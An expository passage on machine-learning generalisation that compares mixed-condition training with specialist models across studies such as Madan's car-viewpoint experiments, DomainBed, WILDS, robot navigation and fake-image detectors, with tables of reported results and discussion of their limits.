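A mixed model usually trains on more data and more conditions than a specialist, as Google's pooled speech recogniser did, so its higher accuracy could come from either. Suppose an engineer has 100 hours of office recordings. Replacing 50 of them with street recordings keeps the total fixed, and the change in accuracy is the benefit of variety minus the loss from having fewer office hours. Adding 100 street hours instead keeps the office hours fixed, and the change is the benefit of variety plus the benefit of a larger total. Neither comparison fully isolates variety, and the two agree only if extra hours from the same place have stopped improving accuracy.

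### More combinations in the same number of pictures

Madan, Henry and colleagues, in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, varied the number of conditions in the training set while keeping the number of pictures fixed. One of their datasets has 15,000 computer-rendered street scenes, each showing one of five car models from one of five ranges of angle between front and side, which makes 25 combinations. They kept five combinations for testing, with every car model and every range of angle appearing once, and built training sets from different numbers of the other 20. Each training set had about 3,400 pictures, which is 680 per combination for a set covering five combinations and 170 for a set covering 20.

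The networks had to name both the car model and the angle, and their score was the geometric mean of the two accuracies (the square root of their product). The team repeated the experiment with 70,000 photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, and with handwritten digits that varied in position or size.

In all of these datasets, training on more combinations substantially improved accuracy on unseen combinations and somewhat lowered it on new pictures of the combinations in the training set. Extra data can't explain either the gain or the loss from mixing.

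Part of the gain probably comes from removing a shortcut. If the training set shows each car model from only one angle, the angle alone predicts the model, and a network can score well without using the car's shape. Each additional angle per car makes the shortcut less reliable. Kempf and colleagues suspected such a shortcut when their network was trained on sketches of only some categories.

More combinations also make it more likely that a training picture resembles a test picture, which is how Mintun and colleagues explained gains on distorted images. Madan and colleagues tested this explanation by starting with the angles closest to the test combinations and adding ever more distant ones. Accuracy on the unseen combinations still rose. More variety also helped with car models absent from every training set, and with views from side to back after training on views from front to side.

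The number of pictures limits what we can conclude from Madan and colleagues' experiment. They enlarged each dataset until accuracy on the unseen combinations stopped improving, then fixed it at that size, so spreading the pictures over more combinations did little harm. More data would still have helped in Li and colleagues' radio experiment, where training on the wide set gave worse results than training on the narrow one.

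### Neurons that respond to the car and ignore the angle

Madan and colleagues explain the improvement by the behaviour of individual neurons in the last convolutional layer. A neuron helps to recognise a car from a new angle if it responds strongly to one car model and about equally from every angle. They scored each neuron on both properties.

For each neuron, they averaged its response to every combination of car and angle and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. The preferred car is the one with the highest average response. If *a* is the average response to the preferred car and *b* the average response to the others, then

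selectivity = (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*).

Invariance is 1 minus the difference between the highest and lowest response to the preferred car across angles. The specialisation score is the geometric mean of selectivity and invariance.

Suppose two neurons both have *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, so both have a selectivity of 0.8. The first neuron's response to its preferred car stays between 0.8 and 1.0 from every angle, so its invariance and specialisation score are both 0.8. The second's drops to 0.5 from one angle, so its invariance is 0.5 and its score is √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.63. A classifier that relies on the second neuron is more likely to miss the car from that angle.

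Neurons for recognising the angle instead respond to one angle and ignore the car. A single neuron can't recognise both the car and the angle, and Madan and colleagues found that the neurons in a network trained on both tasks split into two groups of about equal size. The median specialisation score and accuracy on unseen combinations both rose with the number of training combinations.

Two separate networks, one for each task, did far better on unseen combinations than one shared network, while the shared network was as good or slightly better on familiar combinations. Size doesn't explain the difference on unseen combinations, because separate networks with an eighth as many neurons still beat a very wide shared one. Testing the two designs only on familiar combinations would have missed the advantage of separate networks.

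The evidence for the neurons' role is correlational, as Madan and colleagues didn't alter the neurons of a trained network to see whether its accuracy on new combinations changed. The account also suits tasks where the condition is irrelevant to the answer once the network has extracted the right features. The sensor classifier needed the offset to place its threshold, so a neuron that ignored the offset would not have helped.

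### Mental load with one task left out

Oppelt and colleagues' study of mental load measured variety and amount of data separately. The data come from 96 recording sessions with 83 people. The tasks were the memory test, the driving simulator, the cooking game *Overcooked! 2* and the broom-flying parts of *Hogwarts Legacy*. A network classifies each 40-second stretch of eye-tracking and body signals as easy or demanding.

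The results are AUROC values (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). An AUROC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen demanding stretch a higher score than a randomly chosen easy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC well below 0.5 means the network tends to score easy stretches higher than demanding ones.

The team left out one task at a time, trained on the other three, and tested on people who weren't in the training data. The table gives results for the larger of two network sizes. The scores for single tasks are calculated from the differences the paper reports.

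| Unseen task | Trained on driving only | Best single training task | Mix of the other three | Target specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory test | 0.46 | 0.70 (*Hogwarts Legacy*) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| *Overcooked! 2* | 0.46 | 0.75 (*Hogwarts Legacy*) | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| *Hogwarts Legacy* | 0.28 | 0.81 (*Overcooked! 2*) | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Driving | not applicable | 0.55 (memory test) | 0.41 | 0.88 |

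To measure the effect of variety alone, Oppelt and colleagues cut the mixed training set to the size of each single-task set. The network trained on the smaller mix scored 0.25 to 0.51 higher than the one trained only on driving. The largest gain was on *Hogwarts Legacy*, where the driving network scored 0.28, meaning it ranked most pairs in the wrong order. More than 0.2 of that gain only brought the score up to chance.

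Training on the mix had almost no advantage over training on the best single task. For the larger network, the differences (mix minus best single task) were +0.015 on the memory test, −0.034 on *Overcooked! 2*, −0.021 on *Hogwarts Legacy* and −0.135 on driving, and only the last was clearly different from zero. Training on the best single task still reached only 0.55 on driving, so neither approach was useful there.

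The mix is still the safer choice for the other three tasks if nobody knows which single task transfers best. A classifier trained on one task picked at random would score 0.59 on average on the memory test, 0.63 on *Overcooked! 2* and 0.60 on *Hogwarts Legacy*, compared with 0.71, 0.72 and 0.79 for one trained on the mix.

The amount of data made little difference, with the full mix beating the reduced one by only 0.004 on average. We can infer little from this about the effect of adding more people, because the team shrank the mix by removing short stretches of signal rather than people. Neighbouring stretches overlap by half, so many of the extra ones in the full mix may have repeated data the network already had.

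On driving, adding variety lowered performance. The size-matched mix scored 0.10 to 0.17 below networks trained only on the memory test or only on *Hogwarts Legacy*, possibly because the signals that reveal mental load differ between tasks. Pupil size alone gave an AUROC of 0.80 on the memory test and 0.64 in driving, where eye movements and facial expressions were more informative. This would be a concept shift, under which training on the other tasks can lower performance.

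The participants also differed, because the driving recordings came from an earlier study with mostly different people and a different setup. Both groups took the memory test, so Oppelt and colleagues could change the group while keeping the task the same. Changing the group lowered the AUROC by 0.09 to 0.22. A simple classifier could also tell the two groups apart from the network's internal values, with an AUROC of about 0.8. The team estimates that the change of group explains about a fifth of the loss on driving and most of the loss on the two games. Some of the variety in the mix therefore came from people and equipment rather than tasks.

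### A second environment for a driving model

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, tested models that drive a simulated car. The models output steering and throttle values, so they are not classifiers, and they are scored by their success rate over short simulated drives. Mallak and Maalouf described each environment by five factors: scene (country or city), season, weather, time of day and other traffic (cars or animals).

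The first model trained on country roads on dry summer days with cars. The second also trained on the same roads at night, and the third added city streets by day to both of these. All three used visual features from BLIP-2, a network pretrained on captioned pictures. The table shows success in per cent, and its second column counts the factors that differ from the first model's training environment.

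| Test environment | Factors changed | One environment | Two environments | Three environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country, summer, dry, day, cars | 0 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| Country, spring, dry, day, animals | 2 | 99.3 | 96.5 | 96.7 |
| City, summer, dry, day, cars | 1 | 60.6 | 70.1 | no score |
| City, summer, dry, night, cars | 2 | 84.8 | 89.2 | no score |
| City, summer, rain, day, cars | 2 | 80.7 | 78.7 | 93.1 |
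| City, summer, rain, day, animals | 3 | 84.8 | 81.0 | 94.1 |

The specialist scored 99.3% on country roads in spring with animals but only 60.6% in the city, although the city test changed only one factor. The number of changed factors is therefore a poor measure of distance from the training conditions. The specialist also did better in the city in rain or at night than on a dry day, which suggests that the stretches of road in each test differed in difficulty.

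Adding night driving as a second training environment raised success in the dry, daytime city by 9.5 points, from 60.6% to 70.1%, but lowered it by 1.7 points on the original roads. In the other three city tests used for both models, success rose by 4.4 points at night and fell by 2.0 and 3.8 points in rain, so the average gain across all four was about 2 points. Success jumped to 93.1% and 94.1% when the third environment added city streets to the training data.

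Mallak and Maalouf don't state how much data each of the three models trained on, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of amount. It also has no target specialist for the city, and the success rates have no error ranges.

Another of their comparisons is meant to show the effect of the amount of data. A model without the BLIP-2 features averaged 45.4% on unseen environments after training on five drives recorded in spring, and 57.2% after training on 14 recorded in summer. Training on five summer drives gave 52.4%, so the larger number of drives accounts for 4.8 of the 11.8 points and the season for the rest. A single autumn drive gave 51.5%, more than the five spring drives, so choosing the right condition mattered at least as much as adding data.

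### Equal scale, but not an unseen city

Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, matched the amount of data exactly. The models, which again are not classifiers, receive the positions and speeds of vehicles for the first part of a traffic scene and predict an internal summary of the rest. The "surprise score" is the prediction error, so lower is better. The test scenes come from Miami and Austin.

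| Training data | Scenes | Surprise score | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan (several US cities and Singapore) | 63,000 | 0.273 ± 0.008 | 3 |
| Random sample of both datasets | 63,000 | 0.228 ± 0.015 | 3 |
| Argoverse 2 (Miami and Austin) | 200,000 | 0.264 | 1 |
| Both datasets in full | 263,000 | 0.236 ± 0.009 | 3 |

The mixed model scored 16.5% lower than the nuPlan model trained on the same number of scenes, and Jaiswal attributes this to geographic diversity. But the Argoverse 2 scenes come from the test cities, Miami and Austin. They make up about three-quarters of the combined pool, so a random sample of 63,000 contains roughly 48,000 of them. The comparison mainly shows that training on scenes from the test cities improves results in those cities, which are not an unseen condition for the mixed model.

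More surprisingly, the mixed model also beat the model trained on 200,000 scenes from the test cities alone. If that holds, mixing improved performance even with a third of the data. But the result rests on one training run, which became unstable after about 30 passes through the data, and Jaiswal warns against treating it as robust. A matching comparison would have used a specialist trained on 63,000 Argoverse 2 scenes, with three runs.

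Three runs per condition are enough to show a difference as large as that between 0.273 and 0.228, but they only capture the randomness of training, not how the result would change with other cities. The surprise score adds another uncertainty, because each model predicts its own internal summaries. Summaries that vary less from scene to scene are easier to predict, so a model could get a low score without representing the scenes any better.

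### Places against hours

Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, trained small pavement robots to steer towards a goal by imitating people who had driven such robots over the internet. Their dataset has 4,565 hours of driving from 161 places in 35 countries. They trained 21 versions of the same model, varying both the number of places and the hours per place, and tested them on real robots in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana. They excluded all training data collected within 95 kilometres of the test sites.

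With the number of places fixed, more hours of data made almost no difference, and performance seemed to have levelled off at two hours per place. With the total fixed at 128 hours, more places reduced the failure rate. The trend followed a power law with an exponent of −0.229, so doubling the number of places cuts failures by about 15%.

This is the clearest separation of variety from amount, because the grid shows that hours per place had stopped mattering. Spreading 128 hours over 64 places leaves two hours for each, which was apparently enough. More variety helps, but slowly, since by the same formula halving the failures takes about 20 times as many places.

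The team also trained a target specialist for each test site, using 25 hours of driving from that site. The specialists needed 1.86 human interventions per 100 metres, compared with 0.86 for the model trained on 3,600 hours from elsewhere. They tended to repeat the training route and ignore the goal, and one only drove straight ahead. The negative remaining gap means little because the specialists were weak and had far less training data. Adding the 25 hours from each site to the large dataset gives a better comparison. This reduced interventions to 0.67 per 100 metres, so a small gap remained even after training on data from 153 places.

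The models trained on eight places did worse than the trend predicts, because training on that set made the robots spin in circles at the Kenyan site. The problem disappeared when the team added more places. Each larger training set contained the smaller ones, so the trend comes from only one order of adding places. Another order might have produced a different dip or none. There were also few test sites, as Suomela and colleagues acknowledge.

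### Choosing which conditions to add

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) keeps the amount of data fixed while training a language model to program by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Training on 20,000 problems divided among four kinds of exercise gave better results on mathematics tests than training on 20,000 of one kind. However, the single kind was always the same. In the mental-load study, the advantage of mixed training ranged from large to negative depending on the single task used for comparison, so one specialist can't represent all of them.

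Adding more training conditions can also lower performance in unseen ones. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) reports on agents, models that carry out tasks in simulated environments, trained with 256 samples from each environment. Their success rate in unseen environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160, although the larger set had 2.7 times as much data. Success in the training environments also fell, from a peak of 66.3% with 40 environments to 42.1% with 160. The model had apparently not learned the larger set properly, so the drop in unseen environments may be due more to the limits of the training than to a harmful effect of variety. Training on a selection of environments worked better than training on all of them.

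Drawing the training conditions several times makes an experiment less dependent on one lucky or unlucky selection. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, a 2026 paper, describes such a design for coloured, rotated handwritten digits. It divides a fixed number of training pictures among 3 to 17 conditions, draws several sets of conditions for each number of conditions, and trains three networks on each set. The reported spread therefore covers both the choice of conditions and the randomness of training. The design also keeps the test condition out of model selection, so the mix cannot be chosen to suit that condition.

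## Benchmarks that hold out a whole domain

Researchers in domain generalisation, the branch of machine learning concerned with unseen conditions, call an operating condition a domain. Their standard experiment is the leave-one-domain-out test. PACS, a popular dataset for it, contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Researchers train a network on the photographs, paintings and cartoons together and test it on the sketches. They then repeat this with each of the other three domains held out and average the four scores.

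Ordinary mixed training, known as empirical risk minimisation, pools the three training domains and adjusts the network to make as few errors as possible on the pool. It ignores which domain each picture came from, and many researchers hoped to gain accuracy by using that information. They reasoned that a feature that identifies a dog equally well in photographs, paintings and cartoons will probably work in a sketch too, while a feature that works in only one of the three probably won't.

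Some methods push a network to rely on features that stay constant across domains. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the average and spread of the network's internal values. DANN trains a second network to guess the domain from those values, and trains the main network to make the guess fail. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best one in every domain. Group DRO instead gives more weight to whichever domain has the most errors.

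All of these methods rely on an assumption that can't be confirmed from the training domains. Colour, for instance, helps a classifier recognise objects in photographs, paintings and cartoons, but the sketches have no colour.

### Pooled training against eight special methods

By 2020 researchers had published more than thirty such methods, but their scores were hard to compare because they used different networks, settings and rules for choosing the final model. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran plain pooled training and eight special methods on seven image datasets. They tried 20 random combinations of training settings for every method and held-out domain, and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

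Well-tuned pooled training beat the best earlier result on PACS. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, on each domain when that domain was held out of training.

| Unseen domain | Best earlier method | Pooled training |
|---|---|---|
| Art paintings | 83.0 | 88.1 |
| Cartoons | 79.4 | 78.0 |
| Photographs | 96.8 | 97.8 |
| Sketches | 78.6 | 79.1 |
| Average | 84.5 | 85.7 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the improvement came from a larger network, more varied changes to the training pictures and careful tuning. The 97.8% on photographs is weak evidence of how the network handles unseen conditions, because it had trained on ImageNet's photographs before it trained on PACS.

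Another of the seven datasets contains handwritten digits rotated by 0 to 75 degrees in steps of 15. Pooled training scored about 99% on unseen angles between the training angles, but 95.6% at 0 degrees and 96.7% at 75, where the network had to extrapolate.

The 20 networks for each method differ in their settings, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for choosing among them. The first is to keep the network that does best on held-back pictures from the training domains. The second is to leave out each training domain in turn, find the settings that work best on the omitted domains, and retrain with those settings on all the training domains. The third is to keep the network that does best on pictures from the test domain. They treated this rule as an oracle because it isn't available in practice. The table shows accuracy averaged over the seven datasets.

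| Method | Chosen on held-back pictures | Chosen on omitted training domains | Chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| Best of the eight special methods | 67.2 | 64.7 | 69.4 |

No special method beat pooled training by more than a point under any of the rules for choosing settings. The choice of rule mattered more. It moved the average for pooled training by 5.1 points, while the nine methods were within 1.7 points of each other when their settings were chosen on held-back pictures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method as incomplete without such a rule.

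Much of the rule's effect, about four-fifths of the drop from 67.0% to 63.8%, comes from one dataset, a two-class task in which the colour of a handwritten digit is related to the label differently in each domain. This dataset also produces IRM's small lead over pooled training in the last column. IRM scored 70.2% on the coloured digits and pooled training scored 58.5%, but IRM was 1.8 points lower on average on the other six datasets. IRM was designed for problems like the coloured digits, but it beat pooled training clearly there only when the researchers could use the test domain to choose its settings. With the other two rules, it was no more than about two points better.

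### New hospitals and new cameras

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that anyone needs a cartoon classifier trained without cartoons, since labelling a few cartoons is easy. They suggested medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test, and WILDS includes such a test. Koh and colleagues cut microscope slides of lymph nodes from five Dutch hospitals into small patches and trained a network to classify whether each patch contained tumour tissue. They trained it on 302,436 patches from three hospitals, used a fourth to choose the settings, and tested on the fifth, whose slides looked the most unusual.

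A model trained on pooled data from three hospitals correctly classified 93.2% of new patches from those hospitals, 84.9% from a fourth hospital and 70.3% from a fifth. The effect of changing hospital is probably smaller than the 22.9-point drop, because the new patches from the training hospitals came from the same slides as the training patches. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training data, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so those slides weren't simply harder. Adding ten hours of telephone speech to the training data helped Google's recogniser in a similar way.

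Accuracy on the fifth hospital also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points across ten networks that had the same settings but different random starting points. Some networks did well on every hospital, but Koh and colleagues couldn't identify them from their results on the training hospitals or the fourth hospital.

In the wildlife dataset, a network identifies which of 182 species appears in a photograph taken by an automatic camera. It trained on photographs from more than 200 cameras. Koh and colleagues scored it by macro F1. For each species, this measure combines the share of its photographs that the network finds with the share of the network's identifications that are right. It then averages over species, so rare animals count as much as common ones. The network scored 47.0 on the training cameras and 31.0 on new ones. The researchers had split the cameras at random,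 so the new ones should be about equally difficult. The score fell 16 points despite the variety of training cameras, perhaps because the network had learned which animals appear at which location.

The special methods mostly did worse than pooled training. On the fifth hospital, CORAL scored 59.5%, IRM 64.2% and group DRO 68.4%, against 70.3% for pooled training. On new cameras, CORAL gained 1.8 points, while IRM and group DRO each lost at least seven. For the hospitals, tuning selected the weakest available penalty for both CORAL and IRM, which is the setting closest to ordinary pooled training.

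Group DRO did much better at spotting abusive comments about different groups of people, raising accuracy on the worst-served group from 56.0% to 70.0%. But every group was in the training data, so this was a subpopulation shift, and giving a neglected group more weight directly addresses that.

The drops in WILDS are larger than an engineer should expect from a typical change of condition, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets with a large drop. They left out several realistic shifts that caused hardly any drop, such as new locations for a system that recognises objects on the road.

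### What the missing specialists hide

DomainBed and WILDS don't train a specialist for each domain, so their tables don't give the gain from mixing, the remaining gap or the loss from mixing. For example, the 79.1% on PACS sketches doesn't show whether training on photographs and paintings helped, because a network trained only on cartoons might have scored 60% or 79%. It also doesn't show how close the result is to a specialist's, because a network trained on sketches might have reached 82% or 98%.

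This also weakens the comparison of methods. Nine methods within two points of each other could all be close to the best attainable accuracy or all be far from it, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concede that they can't tell which. Kempf and colleagues' smaller experiment with CLIP did include a photo specialist and a model trained on all styles, so it could show that mixing recovered about 40% of the loss on sketches.

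For some of the WILDS datasets, comparison with a model trained on both the training and test conditions gives a rough idea of the remaining gap. In the task of recognising which of 1,139 genetic treatments cells received from microscope pictures, accuracy was 29.9% on new laboratory batches and 39.8% when the training data included pictures from those batches. For wheat heads in new countries, the figures were 49.6% and 63.3%. These gaps of 10 and 14 points are probably underestimates, because the comparison models were trained on a mixture of conditions.

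### Specialists and mixed models on digits and organs

Ozkan and Boix (2023), in *Multi-domain improves out-of-distribution and data-limited scenarios for medical image analysis*, trained a specialist for each domain. Their first dataset has handwritten digits on five different backgrounds. Each specialist learned the digits on one background, and the mixed model learned them on all five. The specialists did badly on other backgrounds. In one test, the team removed half of the 2s on one background from training. That background's specialist scored 0.95 on the remaining 2s there and 0.71 on 2s with the other backgrounds. For the other nine digits, the scores were 0.94 and 0.77.

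The main experiment removed a single combination, such as all the 2s on one background. The mixed model had trained on 2s on the other backgrounds and recognised many of the removed 2s. The specialist for that background had trained on no 2s, so it could not recognise any. Giving the specialists up to five times as many pictures, to match the mixed model's total, made them as accurate as the mixed model on the combinations they had trained on but didn't help with the missing one. This test is closer to Madan and colleagues' unseen combinations of car and angle than to an unseen domain, because the mixed model had trained on every background.

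Ozkan and Boix also tested whether the mixed model was transferring what it had learned about digits. They relabelled the data so that each class contained two unlike digits, for example 0 in one domain and 5 in the other. When they removed all pictures of one digit, accuracy fell to chance. Mixing helped only when the domains shared features that identified the class.

They repeated the comparison on two medical image datasets. In the first, the networks identified 11 organs in body scans taken from three directions. The specialised networks and the mixed model were about equally accurate on familiar combinations, and remained so when the team gave each combination of organ and direction 600 training pictures. In the second, the networks recognised nine organs in six kinds of image, including X-rays, ultrasound and magnetic resonance scans. The mixed model was about 8% more accurate on both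 familiar and missing combinations.

Mixing therefore did not lower accuracy in any of the three datasets, but the conditions were favourable. The organ is the same whatever the scanner, so the right rule for one domain doesn't conflict with the right rule for another. The specialists for the six kinds of image also had only 8,433 training and validation pictures between them. The 8% is a rough figure because the test set had 688 pictures spread over 54 combinations.

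### When familiar and unfamiliar accuracy rise together

DomainBed's pooled training did well partly because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used ordinary ways of improving accuracy on familiar data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that models with higher accuracy on familiar data are often more accurate on shifted data too. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on its training domain against its accuracy on a shifted one.

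They plotted accuracies on a scale stretched by the inverse of Φ, the function from the sensor example. An accuracy of 84.1% becomes 1, because Φ(1) is 0.841, and 50% becomes 0. On this scale the models lay close to a straight line. The line explained 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models tested on a newly collected version of a dataset of small pictures, and 98.4% among 162 models tested on satellite images from later years.

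The line usually lies below the line where the two accuracies are equal. In an invented example, a shift lowers every model by 0.5 on the stretched scale. A model with 84.1% accuracy on familiar data then gets Φ(0.5), or 69.1%, on the shifted data, and one with 97.7% gets Φ(1.5), or 93.3%. The better model loses about 4 points and the weaker one 15, although both are on the same line.

Changing the size of the network, the training time or the amount of training data only moved a model along the line. More data from the same condition improved accuracy on the shifted data only as much as the line predicted from the gain in familiar accuracy. Models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line for the wildlife cameras but stayed on the usual line for the satellite images. This fits the earlier evidence that varied training data can have an effect that extra hours from the same place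 can't, though only if the variety is relevant.

The hospital slides were a clear exception. Models that were right on 95% of patches from the training hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on the new hospital. Some kinds of artificial noise were also exceptions.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a strong correlation between models' accuracy on familiar and unseen domains is a sign of a poor benchmark. They are concerned about shortcuts that work in training and fail in use. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of X-rays of collapsed lungs, many of which showed a chest tube that doctors had inserted after the diagnosis. A network that looks for the tube scores well on these X-rays but misses patients who haven't been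 treated yet.

If the test hospital also took its X-rays after treatment, the network would do well there too. Relying more on the tube would raise both accuracies, so the models' accuracies would fall along a line. If the test X-rays came from untreated patients, the networks that relied most on the tube would do best on familiar X-rays and worst on the new ones, which would break the line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues formalised the conditions under which a shift exposes shortcuts and proved that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmark datasets they checked still had the line.

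On their account, pooled training matched the specialised methods because models that relied on the shortcuts those methods try to remove seldom lost accuracy on these datasets. The coloured digits support this, since IRM's advantage appeared there. The hospital slides don't, because pooled training beat the three specialised methods there even though the slides have no line. DomainBed's result seems to hold for shifts like those in its datasets but not to settle the question for shifts that reverse a shortcut. The specialised methods wouldn't necessarily win on better benchmarks, either.

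A straight-line relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data can also hide failures within a dataset. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets and found groups of examples on which models with higher familiar accuracy did worse, sometimes making up more than half of the test set. Groups that large, whose examples also had something recognisable in common, are unlikely to be flukes, even though a search for exceptions will usually find some. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relationship.

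### Which remedy for which shift

A shortcut that fails is only one way conditions can change. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) compares 19 methods on three kinds of shift, using six datasets and more than 85,000 trained models. Four of the datasets contain pictures of simple shapes or toys, and the other two are the hospital slides and the wildlife camera images. The table illustrates the shifts using the example of a network that has to name a shape whatever its colour.

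| Shift | Training data in the example | What helped most consistently |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Mostly blue ellipses and red hearts | Altered pictures from a network trained to change the condition |
| Low-data drift | Only a handful of red shapes | Pretraining on ImageNet |
| Unseen data shift | No red shapes, but several other colours | Pretraining on ImageNet and standard picture changes such as cropping |

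CycleGAN was the method that helped with the spurious correlation. It is a network that can learn to redraw a red heart as a blue one, which breaks the link between colour and shape in the training data. The last row covers a mixed model in an unseen condition, where methods that look for constant features gave limited help. DANN was the best of them, but it was rarely much better than altering the pictures.

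The ranking of methods changed with the dataset. Pretraining did best on the simple shapes, and image augmentation or DANN did best on the hospital slides. For the wildlife cameras, the choice of network mattered more than any added method. Random colour changes were essential in two of the shape datasets but harmful on the hospital slides. When the task in one dataset was to identify colour instead of shape, every method handled unseen shapes perfectly.

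Wiles and colleagues conclude that the field has made progress over pooled training. This seems to contradict DomainBed, but the two studies use different baselines. DomainBed's pooled training already used altered pictures and a network pretrained on ImageNet, which are the main improvements that Wiles and colleagues report over a plain network. Both studies support trying pretraining and suitable picture changes before the special methods.

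### Starting from a foundation model

Foundation models are pretrained on much of the web rather than just ImageNet. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *CoDoL* that CLIP averages 90.32% on the four PACS domains without any training on PACS. DomainBed's pooled training scored 85.73%, even though it trained on three of the four domains each time. Part of the 4.6-point difference may come from the network rather than the data, so the difference isn't a clean estimate of the value of web training.

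Adding the domain's name, such as "cartoon", to the phrases that CLIP matches with each picture raised its accuracy to 93.17%. This resembles the sensor's second output, but somebody has to know and name the condition, which is easier for cartoons than for a hospital's staining chemicals.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that web collections contain many drawings, so these high scores don't show how well CLIP copes with unseen conditions. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, 2024) raises the same problem for ImageNet, since labelled pretraining can leak information about the test domain. It proposes training from scratch or pretraining without labels, and testing on several domains instead of one.

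Such rules bring the test domain closer to being unseen, but they also move the experiment away from what an engineer would do. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had warned that restricting modern techniques distorts a benchmark. An engineer choosing a model for a new hospital wants to know how well the best available model will do there, even if its pretraining included similar slides, while a researcher testing whether variety prepares a model for the unfamiliar has to exclude such models.

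Inconsistent testing has reappeared with classifiers that combine several kinds of input. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) applies DomainBed's approach to nine such methods, using the same networks, data splits and model-selection rules for all of them. It also tests them with corrupted inputs and with one kind of input missing, two common conditions that earlier comparisons left out.

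## Detectors whose conditions an opponent chooses

A forger can wait until a detector has been trained and then choose the program that makes the fake photograph, whereas weather, microphones and hospital scanners change independently of the classifier. An average over conditions assumes that each condition occurs with a fixed frequency, but here the opponent sets the frequencies.

In the invented example of the office, street and factory, only each model's lowest score matters if an opponent chooses where every recording takes place. The lowest scores are 75% for the mixed model, 72% for the factory specialist, 66% for the street specialist and 58% for the office specialist. The street specialist is therefore a worse choice against an opponent than the factory specialist, even though its average is higher (79.3% against 77.3%).

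An opponent who can choose a setting for each command separately may do more damage. The mixed model gets 8%, 12% and 25% of commands wrong in the three settings. If the commands that fail in the office and on the street also fail in the factory, the opponent can't push the error above 25%. If no command fails in more than one setting, the opponent can push it to 45%. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define the worst-case error as the share of inputs on which at least one condition makes the classifier fail. The average error is the mean of the error rates on the separate conditions. The guarantee for reweighted training conditions covers an opponent who changes the shares of the conditions, but not one who matches conditions to inputs.

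*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls training for the worst case overly conservative. It proposes a middle course, probabilistic robustness, which allows errors on a small proportion of the possible changes to an input. That suits changes that happen by chance, but an opponent would search for the changes that cause errors. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) objects to averages for this reason. A figure such as "90% of inputs withstand attack" gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack.

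### A fake-image detector trained on one generator

A fake-image detector classifies pictures as real or machine-made. Its operating condition is the generator, the program that made the fake, and each generator leaves slightly different traces in the pixels.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, trained a specialist detector, a ResNet-50, on 720,000 pictures, half of them real photographs and half made by a single generator, ProGAN. They tested it on ProGAN and ten other generators. Pictures often lose quality when people store and share them, so the team also tried blurring a random half of the training pictures, compressing a random half as JPEG files, or both. The table gives average precision in per cent, where guessing scores 50. BigGAN and GauGAN generate whole pictures, and SAN enlarges photographs.

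| Changes to training pictures | BigGAN | GauGAN | SAN | Face swaps | Average of all 11 | Lowest of all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | 67.0 | 93.6 | 98.2 | 90.1 | 67.0 |
| Blur | 82.5 | 74.7 | 53.7 | 95.1 | 84.4 | 53.7 |
| JPEG | 87.8 | 97.5 | 78.1 | 88.1 | 93.0 | 78.1 |
| Blur and JPEG | 88.2 | 98.1 | 63.9 | 66.3 | 90.8 | 63.9 |

Training with both blur and JPEG compression made detection much better on BigGAN and GauGAN and much worse on SAN and face swaps. The average score rose by 0.7 points but the lowest fell by 3.1, so a forger would have switched from GauGAN to SAN. SAN enlarges photographs, which adds only fine detail, and a detector that has learned to cope with blur has probably learned to ignore fine detail. JPEG compression alone gave the best average and the best worst-case score.

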